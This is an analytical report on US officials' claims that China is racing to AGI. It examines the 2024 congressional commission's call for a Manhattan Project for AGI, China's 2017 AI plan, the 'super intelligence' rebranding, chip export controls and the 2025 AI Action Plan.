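# US government and congressional views that China is racing to AGI

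## What it means to say that China is racing to AGI

Since 2022, US officials and members of Congress have often defended limiting chip exports, spending public money on artificial intelligence (AI) and regulating the AI industry lightly by saying that the United States is in a race with China. Some of them add that the race is for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work that people do. Hardly anyone disputes that China's government wants a strong AI industry, but people disagree about whether the leaders of the Chinese Communist Party (the Party), which directs the Chinese state, want AGI in particular and whether they are hurrying to get it before the Americans do.

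Whether China is racing to AGI affects the case for a US crash program to build it. Such a program begins to look like self-defense if China is rushing toward a decisive technology, but it may start the race if China is doing something else.

### AGI and superintelligence

Researchers don't agree on a definition of AGI. A common one, used here, is AI that matches or exceeds human ability across all or nearly all cognitive tasks. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best human minds in virtually every field. A system that performed as well as a competent professional in every occupation, but never outdid the leading people in any of them, would be AGI but not superintelligence.

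Official usage blurs the line between AGI and superintelligence. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a program modeled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. According to The Washington Times (2024), the Commission defined AGI as systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains", and added that they would outdo the sharpest human minds at every task. The quoted words describe AGI in the ordinary sense, but the addition comes close to describing superintelligence. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, quotes a technology executive, Guy Zidkia, who defines superintelligence as intelligence that "surpasses the best human minds across virtually every field", which is nearly the Commission's definition of AGI. The difference affects what counts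 as evidence that China is racing to AGI. A Chinese ministry that funds flexible, general-purpose systems may be working toward AGI in the ordinary sense, but its funding is very weak evidence that it wants to build machines that outperform every human expert.

### Who speaks for the US government

The Commission made the most explicit official call for an AGI race, but it has the least power of the relevant government bodies. According to the Commission's *Charter*, Congress created it in October 2000 to monitor the national security implications of trade and economic ties with China. The leaders of the two parties in the House and Senate each choose three of its 12 members. It must send Congress a report with recommendations by December 1 every year. It can hold hearings, take testimony, and request information from the Defense Department and the Central Intelligence Agency, but it cannot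 pass laws, fund programs or give orders to agencies.

Two details in the statute affect how much weight the Commission's statements deserve. Congress listed eleven subjects that each report must cover, from Chinese military strategy and cyber operations to the safety of imported food. The list does not name AI, and the law does not require the Commission to estimate how likely a Chinese AGI program is. The law also requires a classified version of the report as well as a public one, so the members may have seen evidence that outsiders have not, though that is no reason to assume such evidence exists.

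Congressional committees hold hearings, publish reports and draft bills. A committee chair's statement that China is racing to AGI is not legally binding. A bill becomes law when both chambers pass it and the president signs it, or when Congress overrides a veto. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces export controls, which companies must obey. The president can direct the executive branch through executive orders but cannot use them to change a statute. Ballotpedia's *Executive Order* (2025) describes these orders as numbered documents that appear in the Federal Register and cite the authority behind them. A presidential speech can indicate where policy is going, but it has no legal force of its own.

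### Four statements that people run together

When someone in one of these bodies says that China is racing to AGI, the speaker may have any of four things in mind:

- The leadership claim: China wants to lead the world in AI.
- The AGI-goal claim: the Chinese state has made AGI one of its aims.
- The race claim: China's leaders put speed first in order to reach AGI before the United States.
- The precaution argument: the United States should act as if China were racing, because it might be, and warning could come too late.

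The leadership claim is the easiest to support, because governments that want to lead an industry usually announce it, and their published targets, budgets and leaders' speeches are good evidence. But a country could lead the world in AI without ever trying to make a system that matches people at nearly every task. It could lead by running the most automated factories, or by supplying the cheap models that companies elsewhere build on.

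The claim that AGI is China's goal calls for more specific evidence, ideally a Party or government document that names AGI, defines it, and assigns it money and a responsible ministry. Chinese companies' ambitions are weaker evidence, because a founder's desire to build AGI doesn't show that the government shares it. The usual Chinese term for AGI can also mean general-purpose AI, so translation is part of the dispute. Even a clear official goal would leave open how fast China intends to move. Beijing could treat AGI as a research aim for the 2040s, or it could plan to follow the American companies closely and copy what works, which is cheaper than going first.

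The claim that China is racing to AGI is about its leaders' priorities, and what they give up for AGI is better evidence of those priorities than what they say, which is poor evidence. They might concentrate the country's scarce compute (the chips and computing capacity for training and running AI models) in one or two laboratories, leaving less for the banks, hospitals and factories that also want it. They might also set a deadline, or waive the safety and censorship rules that slow the release of new models. Rapid progress by Chinese companies would not be enough to show that the leaders are racing, because competition among those companies could produce the same speed whatever the Party wanted. Even if the claim is true, it does not settle what the United States should do. Possible responses include an American sprint to AGI, tighter security at American laboratories, export controls and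 negotiation.

Unlike the other three statements, the precaution argument is about American choices under uncertainty, and it can be sound even if China is not racing. In its simplest form, let *p* be the probability that China is racing, *B* the harm that early American action would prevent if so, and *C* the downside of acting. Acting early is worthwhile when *p* × *B* is greater than *C*. If the harm is the permanent loss of military parity, a *p* of 5 or 10 percent might be enough. The relevant evidence is how long China could hide a large AGI program and whether the United States could catch up after discovering one.

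The precaution argument has two difficulties. *B* covers only the harm that the American action would prevent, which may be much less than the whole harm of losing. And *p* may change, because Chinese leaders who see the United States start a crash program may start one themselves. The argument also supports only the claim that China might be racing. Officials who drop the "might" are making the race claim, and they need evidence for it.

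Michael Kuiken, a member of the Commission who has since become its vice chair, told Axios (2025) that AGI "seems to be the direction that everyone is headed" and argued that it was critical for the United States to be the first mover. The first statement is a hedged form of the AGI-goal claim that covers companies as well as countries, and the second is a recommendation. Neither is about how fast China's leaders want to go.

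### The test of China's 2017 plan

The New Generation AI Development Plan, which China's cabinet, the State Council, issued in July 2017, is a useful test of these distinctions. By 2020 China was to keep pace with the most advanced countries. By 2025 it was to make major breakthroughs in basic theory and lead the world in some technologies and applications. By 2030 its theory, technology and applications were all to be at a world-leading level, with China as a major center of AI innovation. The core AI industry was to be worth more than 150 billion yuan in 2020, 400 billion in 2025 and 1 trillion in 2030.

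This supports the leadership claim about as directly as a public document can. The claim that China's goal is AGI is harder to judge. The plan includes research on brain-inspired computing and on machines that learn autonomously, either of which could lead toward more general systems. Some readers interpret this research as an AGI program under other names, while others think any science ministry would list the same promising fields.

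The phrase in the plan that best supports the race claim comes near the beginning, where the State Council lists building a "first-mover advantage" as one of the plan's purposes. This is competitive language, and Kuiken used almost the same words eight years later. But the State Council applied the phrase to AI development in general. The plan covers thirteen years, sets no date for AGI, and pairs its industrial targets with work on laws, ethical norms and safety assessment, none of which suggests a sprint. A document from 2017 also cannot establish what the Party's leaders want in 2026, because AI has changed a great deal since then.

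### Three meanings of "race"

American officials also use the word "race" for three different contests, and China could be running hard in one of them while ignoring another.

Kuiken meant a race to a threshold. He mentioned the space race and the Apollo program, and those comparisons fit because whoever reaches AGI first would get most of the benefit. The usual reasoning is that an AGI could do AI research and help build its own successor, which could do the same, until a lead of a few months became too large to close. One objection is that the winner has to be able to control what it has built. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, whom Giella quotes, finds it hard to imagine people keeping control of such a process if nothing constrained it. If he is right, reaching AGI first could be a disaster for the winner too.

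More often, officials mean keeping a lead. In July 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI and crypto czar, spoke of "a global competition now to lead in artificial intelligence" and said that the United States should win it, as CIO Dive reported. President Donald Trump's June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, opens by stating that the country "continues to lead the world" in AI. This kind of contest has no end point, so a country that loses the lead can regain it, and being second is still valuable.

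The remaining contest is for markets and technical standards. VOA's *Trump Advances US Leadership in AI*, an editorial from the US government's broadcaster, describes a July 2025 order to promote exports of "full-stack" American AI packages to allies and partners. The stack is the set of layers that an AI service depends on, from chips to models and applications. The Commission's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* uses the same idea in its AI chapter, titled "Silicon to Sovereignty: China's Bid to Control the AI Stack from Wafer to Weights". This is a claim about who will supply the world's AI, and it could be true even if China had no interest in AGI.

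Officials do not always make clear which contest they mean. In a November 2025 order, Trump declared that America was "in a race for global technology dominance" in AI, which could describe any of the three. The distinction matters for policy because selling advanced chips to China may help American firms hold a market but may also help a Chinese laboratory reach a threshold sooner. Evidence about one contest is also a poor guide to another. The popularity of China's open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, shows strength in the contest for markets but is weak evidence about what the Party wants from AGI.

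### The renaming of AI as "super intelligence"

Official documents from late September 2026 onward need extra care because the executive branch has changed its word for AI. On September 22, Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that all US documents would replace "artificial" with "super". Walker (2026), in *Trump wants to rebrand AI as "super intelligence"*, noted that superintelligence already meant intelligence beyond human capabilities, and that it was unclear whether Trump meant to invoke that idea. A week after the speech, Trump signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026).

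The history of the name "super intelligence" suggests that it is branding more than a forecast. Hendrix (2026), in *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?*, traces it to July 2025, when Trump complained at the launch of his AI Action Plan that he disliked anything artificial. He tried out "supreme intelligence" that December. Days before the UN speech, he asked his followers on social media to choose among "superior", "extreme" and "supreme". He would probably not have treated these words as interchangeable if he were announcing that machines had overtaken the best human minds.

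In the order, Trump told agencies to use "super intelligence" and "SI" in correspondence, websites, reports and other non-statutory documents, as far as the law permits, and not to "acknowledge" the old term. Dickey, in *AI by any other name?*, explains that the order uses the definition already in federal law, so "super intelligence" covers exactly what "artificial intelligence" covered before. That definition includes any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions to serve objectives people have set, which would seem to cover an ordinary spam filter. Existing statutes, regulations and contracts keep their wording, according to *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. Trump also gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to propose a new legal definition to put before Congress.

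One passage offers some evidence for the opposite view. In it, Trump justified the change partly by the growing powers of the most advanced systems, which he described as opening "a new era of Super Intelligence". This may express a belief about superintelligence, but in the same passage he praised the systems because they "amplify human ingenuity", which is a much weaker claim than saying they surpass it.

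Agencies have followed the order unevenly. Giella found that the Energy Department had announced awards to advance "the frontiers of Super Intelligence for science", while half of the 12 projects from its Office of Science in the announcement still used the term "AI". Her clearest example is the State Department's page on Pax Silica, an initiative to strengthen the global supply chain for AI. The page calls it the department's "flagship effort on Super Intelligence" but uses "AI" four times further down, and both terms refer to the same technology. A researcher searching for the new phrase could therefore mistake a change of vocabulary for evidence that the State Department expects superintelligence or thinks China is pursuing it.

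The order does not bind Congress, so the same words can mean different things in Congress and the executive branch. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, said that Congress would use "SI" only for advanced models that are close to superintelligence or have reached it. In the same week Senator Bernie Sanders called for a ban on superintelligence, by which he did not mean ordinary AI such as spam filters.

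Trump's remarks are the hardest to interpret. "Whoever wins Super Intelligence wins," he said when discussing a new government website, in comments that Hendrix quotes. He added that there would probably be no second place, and then that the United States was ahead of China and he wanted to keep it that way. He did not say what China's leaders are trying to build. If a Commission member had said the first sentence in 2024, it would have sounded like a call to reach superintelligence first. Coming from Trump after the order, it may mean only that being ahead in AI is an advantage. His remarks fit both a race to a threshold, which would have no second place, and an endless contest in which the United States tries to stay ahead.

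## The 2024 call for a Manhattan Project for AGI, and what Congress did next

On November 19, 2024, the Commission sent Congress an annual report, which all 12 members had voted to approve, calling for an AGI program. In a summary volume, *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), the Commission listed the ten most important of its 32 recommendations, with the AGI program first. It asked Congress to "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, referring to the secret US program that built the atomic bomb during the Second World War.

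The Commission proposed that Congress give the executive branch money and broad authority to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data center companies. Congress usually appropriates money a year at a time, so a longer commitment gives a company more reason to build a data center that will take years to pay off. The Commission also proposed that the secretary of defense give "items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem" a DX rating, the higher of the two ratings in the Defense Priorities and Allocations System, which the government uses to give defense orders priority. A supplier that cannot fill all its orders on time must fill DX orders before those with the lower rating, DO, and before ordinary commercial orders. If the rating covered electrical transformers, for example, a city utility could have to wait longer for one because a supplier had to fill an AI data center's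 order first.

The members did not suggest a budget, a deadline or an agency to run the program. They also proposed no safety tests or security rules, although a spy who copied the finished model would give China much of the benefit. Kuiken told Axios that the Commission had more or less left the contracting to the executive branch, and that the Manhattan Project and Apollo had also relied on contracts with industry. The comparison is only partly fair, because the Army also tightly controlled what its wartime contractors built and who knew about it, and the Commission asked for nothing similar.

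The recommendation's definition of AGI would also be hard to apply, because it starts with matching people and ends with surpassing the best of them. An official could not tell from it whether a contractor whose system only equalled people had met the goal.

### The Commission's evidence about China

The recommendation appears in *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies*, a chapter of the Commission's full report that also covers quantum technology, biotechnology and batteries. The Commission found that China was having "mixed success" in AI. The United States and like-minded countries had the advantage in advanced chips. The United States also led in total compute, cloud services and AI models, while it and China each had some advantages in data. The Commission cited industry insiders who thought in early 2024 that Chinese companies were at least a year behind in generative AI, and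 Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, who said they were two years behind.

China could be racing to AGI even if the United States is ahead, since a country that is behind may try harder to catch up. But the case for urgency then depends on what China's leaders were trying to do, and the chapter offers little evidence about that.

Jacob Helberg, a Commission member who also advised the chief executive of the software company Palantir, told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". The chapter's AI section is about 27 pages long but never mentions AGI, which appears only in the recommendation. The chapter alone has 626 endnotes, more than the 344 that one critic counted in the whole report. But the sources in its AI section are about other subjects, such as chip factories, cloud markets, data exchanges and military drones.

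Helberg could still have made a case from the section. Chinese commentators called the 2017 victory of Google's AlphaGo over China's best Go player a "Sputnik moment", and the State Council issued its AI plan two months later. State-led investment in semiconductors was also large, at more than $150 billion since 2014 by one estimate, before a government-backed fund raised another $47.5 billion in 2024. A project to build data centers in the western provinces had attracted about $6.2 billion from the government and more than $28.4 billion from other sources.

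A race to AGI would need this kind of spending, but so would several more ordinary policies. The chip drive began eight years before ChatGPT, and much of the new capacity makes older chips for cars and appliances. The data centers in western China are meant to use cheap land and electricity to serve the whole digital economy. Chinese government departments also aimed to raise national computing power from 197 exaflops in 2023 to 300 in 2025 (an exaflop is a quintillion calculations a second). That increase of about half in two years is fast, but it doesn't look like a crash program.

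Other facts in the section count against the race claim. China was spreading its scarce compute widely. The Commission described about 50 Chinese companies developing models and at least 16 local governments handing out coupons for subsidized computing time. Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, complained in July 2024 that China had too many large language models and was wasting computing power on them. Chinese regulators were also slowing new models by making companies prepare between 20,000 and 70,000 questions to test whether a model's answers were "safe". Companies also had to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 questions that the model should refuse. About half of these were on political ideology and criticism of the Party.

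The evidence about China's military concerns particular uses of AI. Of almost 2,000 contracts that China's armed forces awarded between April and November 2020, 119 appeared to involve AI directly. Autonomous vehicles accounted for 38 percent of those, and intelligence and surveillance systems for 17 percent. The Commission warned that this was a dated snapshot of unclassified purchases from before ChatGPT. The contracts provide no evidence that the military is interested in AGI, though they are too old and limited to show that it isn't.

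### Errors, silence and the missile gap

Critics also found mistakes in the chapter that suggest nobody with much knowledge of AI had checked the draft. The Commission referred to "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed, and called OpenAI "a closed model" when it is a company. It wrote that generative models "transmit algorithms into text", a meaningless phrase. The chapter also lists 33, 28 and 22 overseas clusters of data centers for Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent but gives the total as 81 instead of 83.

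Defenders of the recommendation reply that someone can get product names wrong and still be right that AGI would matter enormously. They have a point, and the errors don't show whether Beijing is racing. But the Commission offered no argument for the race claim, so it was asking readers to take the proposal on trust, and the errors make that harder.

The chapter's omission of a Chinese AGI program is better evidence than its errors, though it has limits. The Commission held six hearings in 2024, including one on emerging technologies, and heard 59 witnesses. If good public evidence of an AGI program had existed, somebody would probably have brought it up, and the members would have had good reason to print it beside their top recommendation. The members also received classified briefings. Their letter to Congress lists Taiwan, Hong Kong and China's overhead surveillance among the topics,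 but not AI. The list gives only examples, so the omission is weak evidence that the briefings did not cover AI.

Some critics compared the race claim to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when defense officials and politicians warned that the Soviet Union had more nuclear missiles than the United States. The warning helped John F. Kennedy win the presidency and justified a military buildup. Better intelligence later showed that the Soviets had four intercontinental missiles while the Americans had dozens. The comparison suits Helberg's statement better than the chapter, because the Commission said plainly that the United States was ahead. The race claim also depends on what China's government intends, which is harder to establish than the number of missiles a country has.

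The Manhattan Project may be the more useful precedent. The Americans began it largely because they feared that Germany would build a bomb first. Late in the war, Allied investigators learned that the German program was far behind. Starting the project was arguably reasonable given what people knew in 1942, even though the fear proved wrong. But the project continued after the German threat disappeared, which is a reason to ask in advance what evidence would end an AGI program.

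### Kuiken's argument from surprise

Kuiken proposed the AGI program to his fellow commissioners, and he gave a better argument for it than the report did. In his February 2025 interview with Axios, he recalled telling them that "we should assume that at any time we are going to be surprised" by how advanced China is. He added that they should not rely on the intelligence agencies to tell them if China was further ahead than anyone had thought. This is largely the precaution argument, so the lack of evidence for a Chinese sprint does not refute it. However, it depends on five premises, some much stronger than others.

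Kuiken assumed that AGI is feasible, saying only that everyone seemed to be heading toward it. The chapter contains no forecast and doesn't discuss how anyone would build it. Companies can all pursue the same goal and be wrong that it is achievable. Still, progress since 2024 has made his assumption much easier to accept.

He also assumed that being first is decisive. The Commission opened the chapter by claiming that a lead in key technologies, particularly those with first-mover advantages, would tip the balance of power. It gave one good example of an entrenched lead, Nvidia's CUDA, which is software for programming AI chips. Nvidia began developing it in 2004, and four million developers now use it, which keeps them buying Nvidia's chips. But the chapter also mentions China's atomic bomb of 1964, which is a counterexample. The United States had the bomb first, lost its monopoly to the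 Soviet Union within four years and could not stop China from building one. Whether a lead in AGI would last as Nvidia's has depends on how fast AGI could improve itself and how easily rivals could copy or steal it, and the Commission discussed neither.

Helberg told Reuters that countries that are first to exploit rapid technological change can often shift the balance of power. But a country can exploit technology invented elsewhere, so his remark supports adopting AI quickly at least as well as it supports racing to build AGI.

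Kuiken's warning about surprise looked prescient by the time of the interview. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had released its R1 model in January 2025, three months after the report's cutoff date, and the model's quality startled many Americans. Randall Schriver, then the Commission's vice chair, told Axios that the timing of the disclosure was "really quite helpful" because the new administration was considering tighter export controls. The release showed that estimates of China's lag could be badly wrong, though it did not show that the Party had ordered a race to AGI.

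The premise about intelligence is harder to assess. An AGI program on the scale of the Manhattan Project would presumably need huge data centers, a lot of electricity and many of China's best researchers, all of which leave traces, though Washington does sometimes miss things and a laboratory could hide an important discovery for a while. In ChinaTalk's *The China Commission's Report*, an interview about the following year's report, Kuiken himself recalled reading some of the most sophisticated intelligence in the world as a Senate aide and then being amazed by what the Commission's staff could find in open sources. If he is right, Congress could get a good deal of warning by funding more collection and analysis, which would cost far less than a race.

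If officials treat the absence of a warning as a reason to act, no finding about China could count against acting. The same reasoning would justify a crash program in any technology a rival might be developing in secret. The argument needs an estimate of how likely a secret Chinese program is, and neither Kuiken nor the Commission offered one.

When Axios asked about losing control of AGI, Kuiken said he would "take American democracy over the Chinese government any day of the week". His answer was about which government should have AGI and did not address whether any government could control it. He did concede that people would have to confront risks along the way. Schriver said he would worry more if Americans were complacent while China surged ahead. Neither explained how a program designed for speed would leave time to solve the control problem.

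Both commissioners who made the public case have had ties to AI companies. Helberg advised Palantir's chief executive, and Kuiken sits on an advisory council at Anthropic, a leading American AI company, according to the Hoover Institution, where he is a visiting fellow. These ties are relevant because the program would pay leading AI companies, but they don't make the commissioners' arguments wrong, and ten other members voted for the same report.

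### Whether racing would pay if China raced

Suppose that Helberg was right and China was certainly racing. The United States might still do better not to race.

To see why, suppose, using invented numbers, that the program would raise the chance of the United States reaching AGI first from 70 to 80 percent. If losing to China would do harm *L*, the program prevents an expected harm of 0.1 × *L*. Suppose also that hurried work raises the chance of losing control of AGI by *x*, and that losing control would do harm *M*. Ignoring its monetary cost, the program is worthwhile only when 0.1 × *L* is greater than *x* × *M*. If the two harms are equal, a ten-percentage-point increase in the risk of losing control cancels the benefit. If losing control is worse, because it would hurt people everywhere, a smaller increase is enough.

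Opponents of racing add that the race could start a war. A nuclear power that expected to lose permanently might sabotage or attack its rival's AGI program before it succeeded. They also doubt that the winner could dominate the loser completely, because the loser would keep its nuclear weapons and might have AGI soon afterward. They prefer negotiated limits, backed by deterrence if necessary.

Supporters of racing can reply that limits would achieve little if China cheated, and the Commission gave them some evidence. China attended Britain's AI safety summit in 2023 and held talks with American officials in Geneva in 2024, but it did not support a US-led declaration on the responsible military use of AI. The Commission dismissed its participation in safety talks as "surface-level engagement". This record is a reason to be cautious about promises that nobody can verify, but it is a weak reason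 not to attempt verification. A crash program would make that attempt harder, because Chinese leaders could cite it as a reason not to cooperate.

### From AGI to dependence on Chinese models

Congress often takes up the Commission's ideas slowly and in pieces. Kuiken told ChinaTalk that the BIOSECURE Act, a bill aimed at Chinese biotechnology companies, began as a Commission idea, and that the annual defense authorization act is full of China policy. In the fiscal 2026 act, Congress addressed AGI on a much smaller scale than the Commission wanted. It directed the Defense Department to set up a steering committee on the future of AI, whose job includes preparing policy for systems that might approach or reach AGI. Creating the committee does not commit the country to a race or show that Congress believed China was racing.

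The Commission itself moved on to other subjects. Its *2025 Annual Report to Congress* (2025), sent to Congress on November 18, 2025, contains 28 recommendations and special studies of manufacturing, energy and space. Kuiken and another commissioner, Leland Miller, discussed the report on ChinaTalk, where they argued for a new agency to run export controls and sanctions, and for treating medicines and other supply chains as matters of national security. The episode's list of topics also includes quantum software and synthetic biology but not AGI. Kuiken had proposed the AGI program, so it is telling that he was now promoting other ideas, though an interview is weak evidence about a report of some 800 pages.

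On April 16, 2026, the House select committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party held a hearing called "China's Campaign to Steal America's AI Edge". The title implies that the US has something worth stealing, and theft would let China follow closely without going first. Chan (2026), who studies China at the Brookings Institution, told the committee in *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D* that Chinese policymakers' goal "is not to achieve AGI" and that they were developing AI at every level from chips to applications. One expert's testimony doesn't settle what China is aiming for, but it directly contradicts what Helberg had told Reuters.

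The House Intelligence Committee still makes the precaution argument. In September, International Business Times' *Not Taking AI Seriously Could Lead To a Catastrophe* (2026) reported the committee's warning that a failure of imagination about AI and other emerging technologies could lead to a disaster like the attacks of September 11, 2001. The warning resembles Kuiken's point about surprise but covers a broader danger. Someone could accept it and spend the money on defending computer networks or tracking terrorists' use of AI, without building AGI any faster.

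Meanwhile the Commission's staff were studying a different problem, the spread of Chinese open-weight models. *Two Loops*, a staff paper published in March (Luong, 2026), described a feedback loop. Most Chinese laboratories publish their models' weights and charge far less for high-end products than foreign competitors. Low prices attract users, their use helps developers improve the models, and the improvements attract more users. Alibaba's Qwen models had become the largest family on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, with more than 100,000 derivatives. The 2024 chapter had raised almost the opposite concern, that Chinese companies were building on open American models.

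The Commission's November 2026 report made proposals in response to this worry. According to Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026), the members wanted to require independent security assessments and time-limited permits for certain uses of Chinese open-weight models, including critical infrastructure, national security and work with sensitive personal data. They also wanted companies to disclose more about where their models came from, and exporters of advanced AI chips to China to certify that the sales would not use up manufacturing capacity the United States needed. None of the proposals Radio Free Asia described is a program to build AGI.

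A Chinese model can end up in an American hospital or power company if it is good enough and cheap, even if better models exist. A Manhattan Project would do little to reduce this dependence, because a company that chooses a free Chinese model over an expensive American one would have the same reason to do so after the United States had built AGI. A cheap American open-weight model would probably help more.

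## What export controls and the AI Action Plan assume about China

Unlike the Commission, which can only advise, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can block exports. It has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022, under two presidents, and its published reasons show what the executive branch thought China would do with the chips. For the first two years, BIS mostly cited weapons and surveillance. Officials later began to worry about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, but they justified the controls without saying that China was racing to AGI.

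### From weapons to frontier AI

Three weeks before the first rule, President Joe Biden's national security adviser made the broad case for such controls in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (Sullivan, 2022). He said the United States had used a "sliding scale", trying to stay only a couple of generations ahead of its competitors. He now wanted "as large of a lead as possible" in foundational technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips. He described a competitor, plainly China, that was "determined to overtake U.S. technological leadership" and would spend almost without limit.

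This is a strong form of the leadership claim. Sullivan never mentioned AGI, and he listed AI among several computing technologies that mattered alongside biotechnology and clean energy. He mentioned the Manhattan Project only to say that the $52 billion Congress had just approved for semiconductors was more than the project had cost in real terms.

The October 2022 rule required licenses to send China advanced chips, computers containing them and some of the equipment for making them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tightened the rule a year later. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) repeated that the chips could help China develop weapons of mass destruction, other advanced weapons and high-tech surveillance. BIS was concerned about AI because models trained on the chips could improve the design and use of those weapons. It also wrote that China wanted such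 models to help it overtake the United States and its allies in military strength.

That is a claim about Chinese intentions, but it isn't one of the four statements about AI leadership, AGI, racing or precaution. A government can want a stronger army without wanting AGI. The military uses BIS had in mind in 2022 were fairly specific, such as faster planning and logistics, radar, signals intelligence and jamming.

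In 2022, BIS worried mainly about how a model could help a weapons designer, but by October 2024 the White House was treating the best models as strategic assets in themselves. In the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Biden wrote that AI might keep becoming "more powerful and general-purpose", and that a single system might take over work that agencies had split among many tools. Brainard (2024), in *Statement from National Economic Advisor Lael Brainard on National Security Memorandum*, called it vital for national security to keep the lead in the most advanced models.

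Biden said that competitors were "working hard to catch up", had made AI a top priority, and might soon spend more on research than American developers could match without government help. The first two points amount to the leadership claim. The third is closer to the precaution argument, because he said only that it might happen. He also thought that foreign states "almost certainly" aimed to obtain American innovations and reuse them, which describes a country that follows closely and copies. His statement of policy does not mention AGI, and it is consistent with expecting either AGI within five years or only much better software for intelligence analysts.

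The race Sullivan described that day was to put AI to use. In a speech reported by the German broadcaster DW, he said the United States had to deploy AI in its security agencies faster than its rivals did in theirs, because those rivals were in "a persistent quest to leapfrog our military and intelligence capabilities".

### The limit on model weights

In January 2025, days before Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) turned the wider concern into regulation. Its earlier rules had rested on the view that China's military and intelligence services could benefit from even a small number of advanced chips. The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) extended the license requirement to the whole world, so that BIS could control where anyone built chip clusters large enough to train the leading models. It also required a license to export the weights of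 some models. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them has the model.

The requirement covered closed models (those whose developers do not publish the weights) trained with at least 10^26 computational operations. An Nvidia H200, a chip that went on sale in 2024, can perform about 10^15 operations a second at the precision often used for training, and might average 40 percent of that in practice. At that rate, 30,000 H200s would need a little over three months to reach the threshold.

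BIS used compute as a stand-in for ability because, for a given design, models trained with more compute tend to perform better. It chose 10^26 because models below that level were already stored all over the world, while government experts thought the next generation would make it much easier to do dangerous things. The dangers BIS listed included chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and mass surveillance. It exempted open-weight models, and also closed models weaker than the best open one, since nobody would have reason to steal those. It also exempted companies based in 18 friendly countries and territories, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, if they met security conditions.

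AGI does not appear in this reasoning either. The threshold is an amount of training effort, and a model could pass it and still be far from AGI. If more capable models are more dangerous in the wrong hands, the rule makes sense whatever China's leaders hope to build.

In May 2025, amid protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. BIS formally removed most of it only in November 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

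### Why chip controls do not need a race

Officials could support these controls without believing the race claim. Under the precaution argument, early action is worthwhile when *p* × *B*, the probability of a race times the harm prevented, is greater than the downside *C*. Chip controls may also prevent harm *W* from better weapons and surveillance, whatever China thinks about AGI, so they are worthwhile when *W* + *p* × *B* is greater than *C*. Even if *p* is zero, they are worthwhile as long as *W* is greater than *C*. The Commission's program had much less justification without a race, because its purpose was to get to AGI first.

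Another reason is that chip factories take years to build, so if the Party decided in 2028 to race, its chances would depend on the chips and factories it already had. BIS was already worried about stockpiling in 2022. When companies complained that the first rule had taken effect too quickly, BIS answered that a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to stock up on parts and equipment.

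The controls have drawbacks. One company warned its member of Congress in 2022 that foreign products, some of them Chinese, would replace the American ones it could no longer sell. If that happens, *W* and *B* shrink over time while American companies keep losing sales. The controls might also push the Party toward the race they are supposed to guard against. These are good reasons to dispute the size of the benefits, but they don't make the controls evidence that Washington believed China was racing to AGI.

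### The prize in the AI Action Plan

In July 2025 the Trump administration published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, which does not mention AGI. The White House wrote on the first page that whoever has "the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards" and gain economic and military benefits. An ecosystem here means the chips, models, applications and customers that depend on one another.

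The Commission had wanted the United States to reach a particular technology first, whereas the White House wanted American companies to have the most customers and the strongest technology, a contest with no finish line. The plan confuses the matter a little by comparing this contest to the space race, as Kuiken had done. It comes closest to the Commission's view when it states that America must have "the most powerful AI systems in the world", but the same sentence adds that the country must lead in applying them. The White House also thought that AI was often held back more by slow adoption in large organizations than by a shortage of good models, which would be an odd thing to emphasize in a sprint to AGI.

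The size of the ecosystem also connects policies that might otherwise look unrelated. The White House asked agencies to repeal rules that hinder AI and to consider a state's AI laws when deciding where to spend federal AI money, so that companies could develop and sell products faster. Quicker permits for data centers, chip factories and power plants would give those companies more compute. Exporting complete packages of American AI would win foreign customers, who might otherwise "turn to our rivals". Tighter export controls would deny compute to adversaries. The White House suggested building location checks into advanced chips and controlling more of the components in chipmaking machines.

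All of this depends on the leadership claim, since there must be a rival that could take the customers, but not on what the Party thinks about AGI. In an introductory statement, Trump said that competitors were racing "to exploit these technologies". That refers to using AI and, like Sullivan's remark, could be true of a country with no interest in AGI.

The plan relies on a clear distinction between allies, who should buy American AI, and adversaries, who should not get the best chips. Trump blurred that distinction within five months.

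### Selling chips to China while restricting rentals

In December 2025 Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China, with the US government taking 25 percent of the proceeds. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) set the terms in January. The bureau would now review each license application individually instead of presuming denial. The seller had to certify that the exports would not delay American customers' orders or take factory capacity from chips meant for them. It could ship China at most half as many of a given chip as it had shipped to American customers. An independent American laboratory had to test the chips, and the buyer had to screen anyone who used them remotely.

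These conditions are significant, but the H200 is also a powerful chip. BIS rates chips by "total processing performance", which combines operations per second with the precision of the numbers involved. A score of 4,800 or more puts a chip in the most tightly controlled class. The H200 scores about 15,800, and the new policy covers chips that score up to 21,000.

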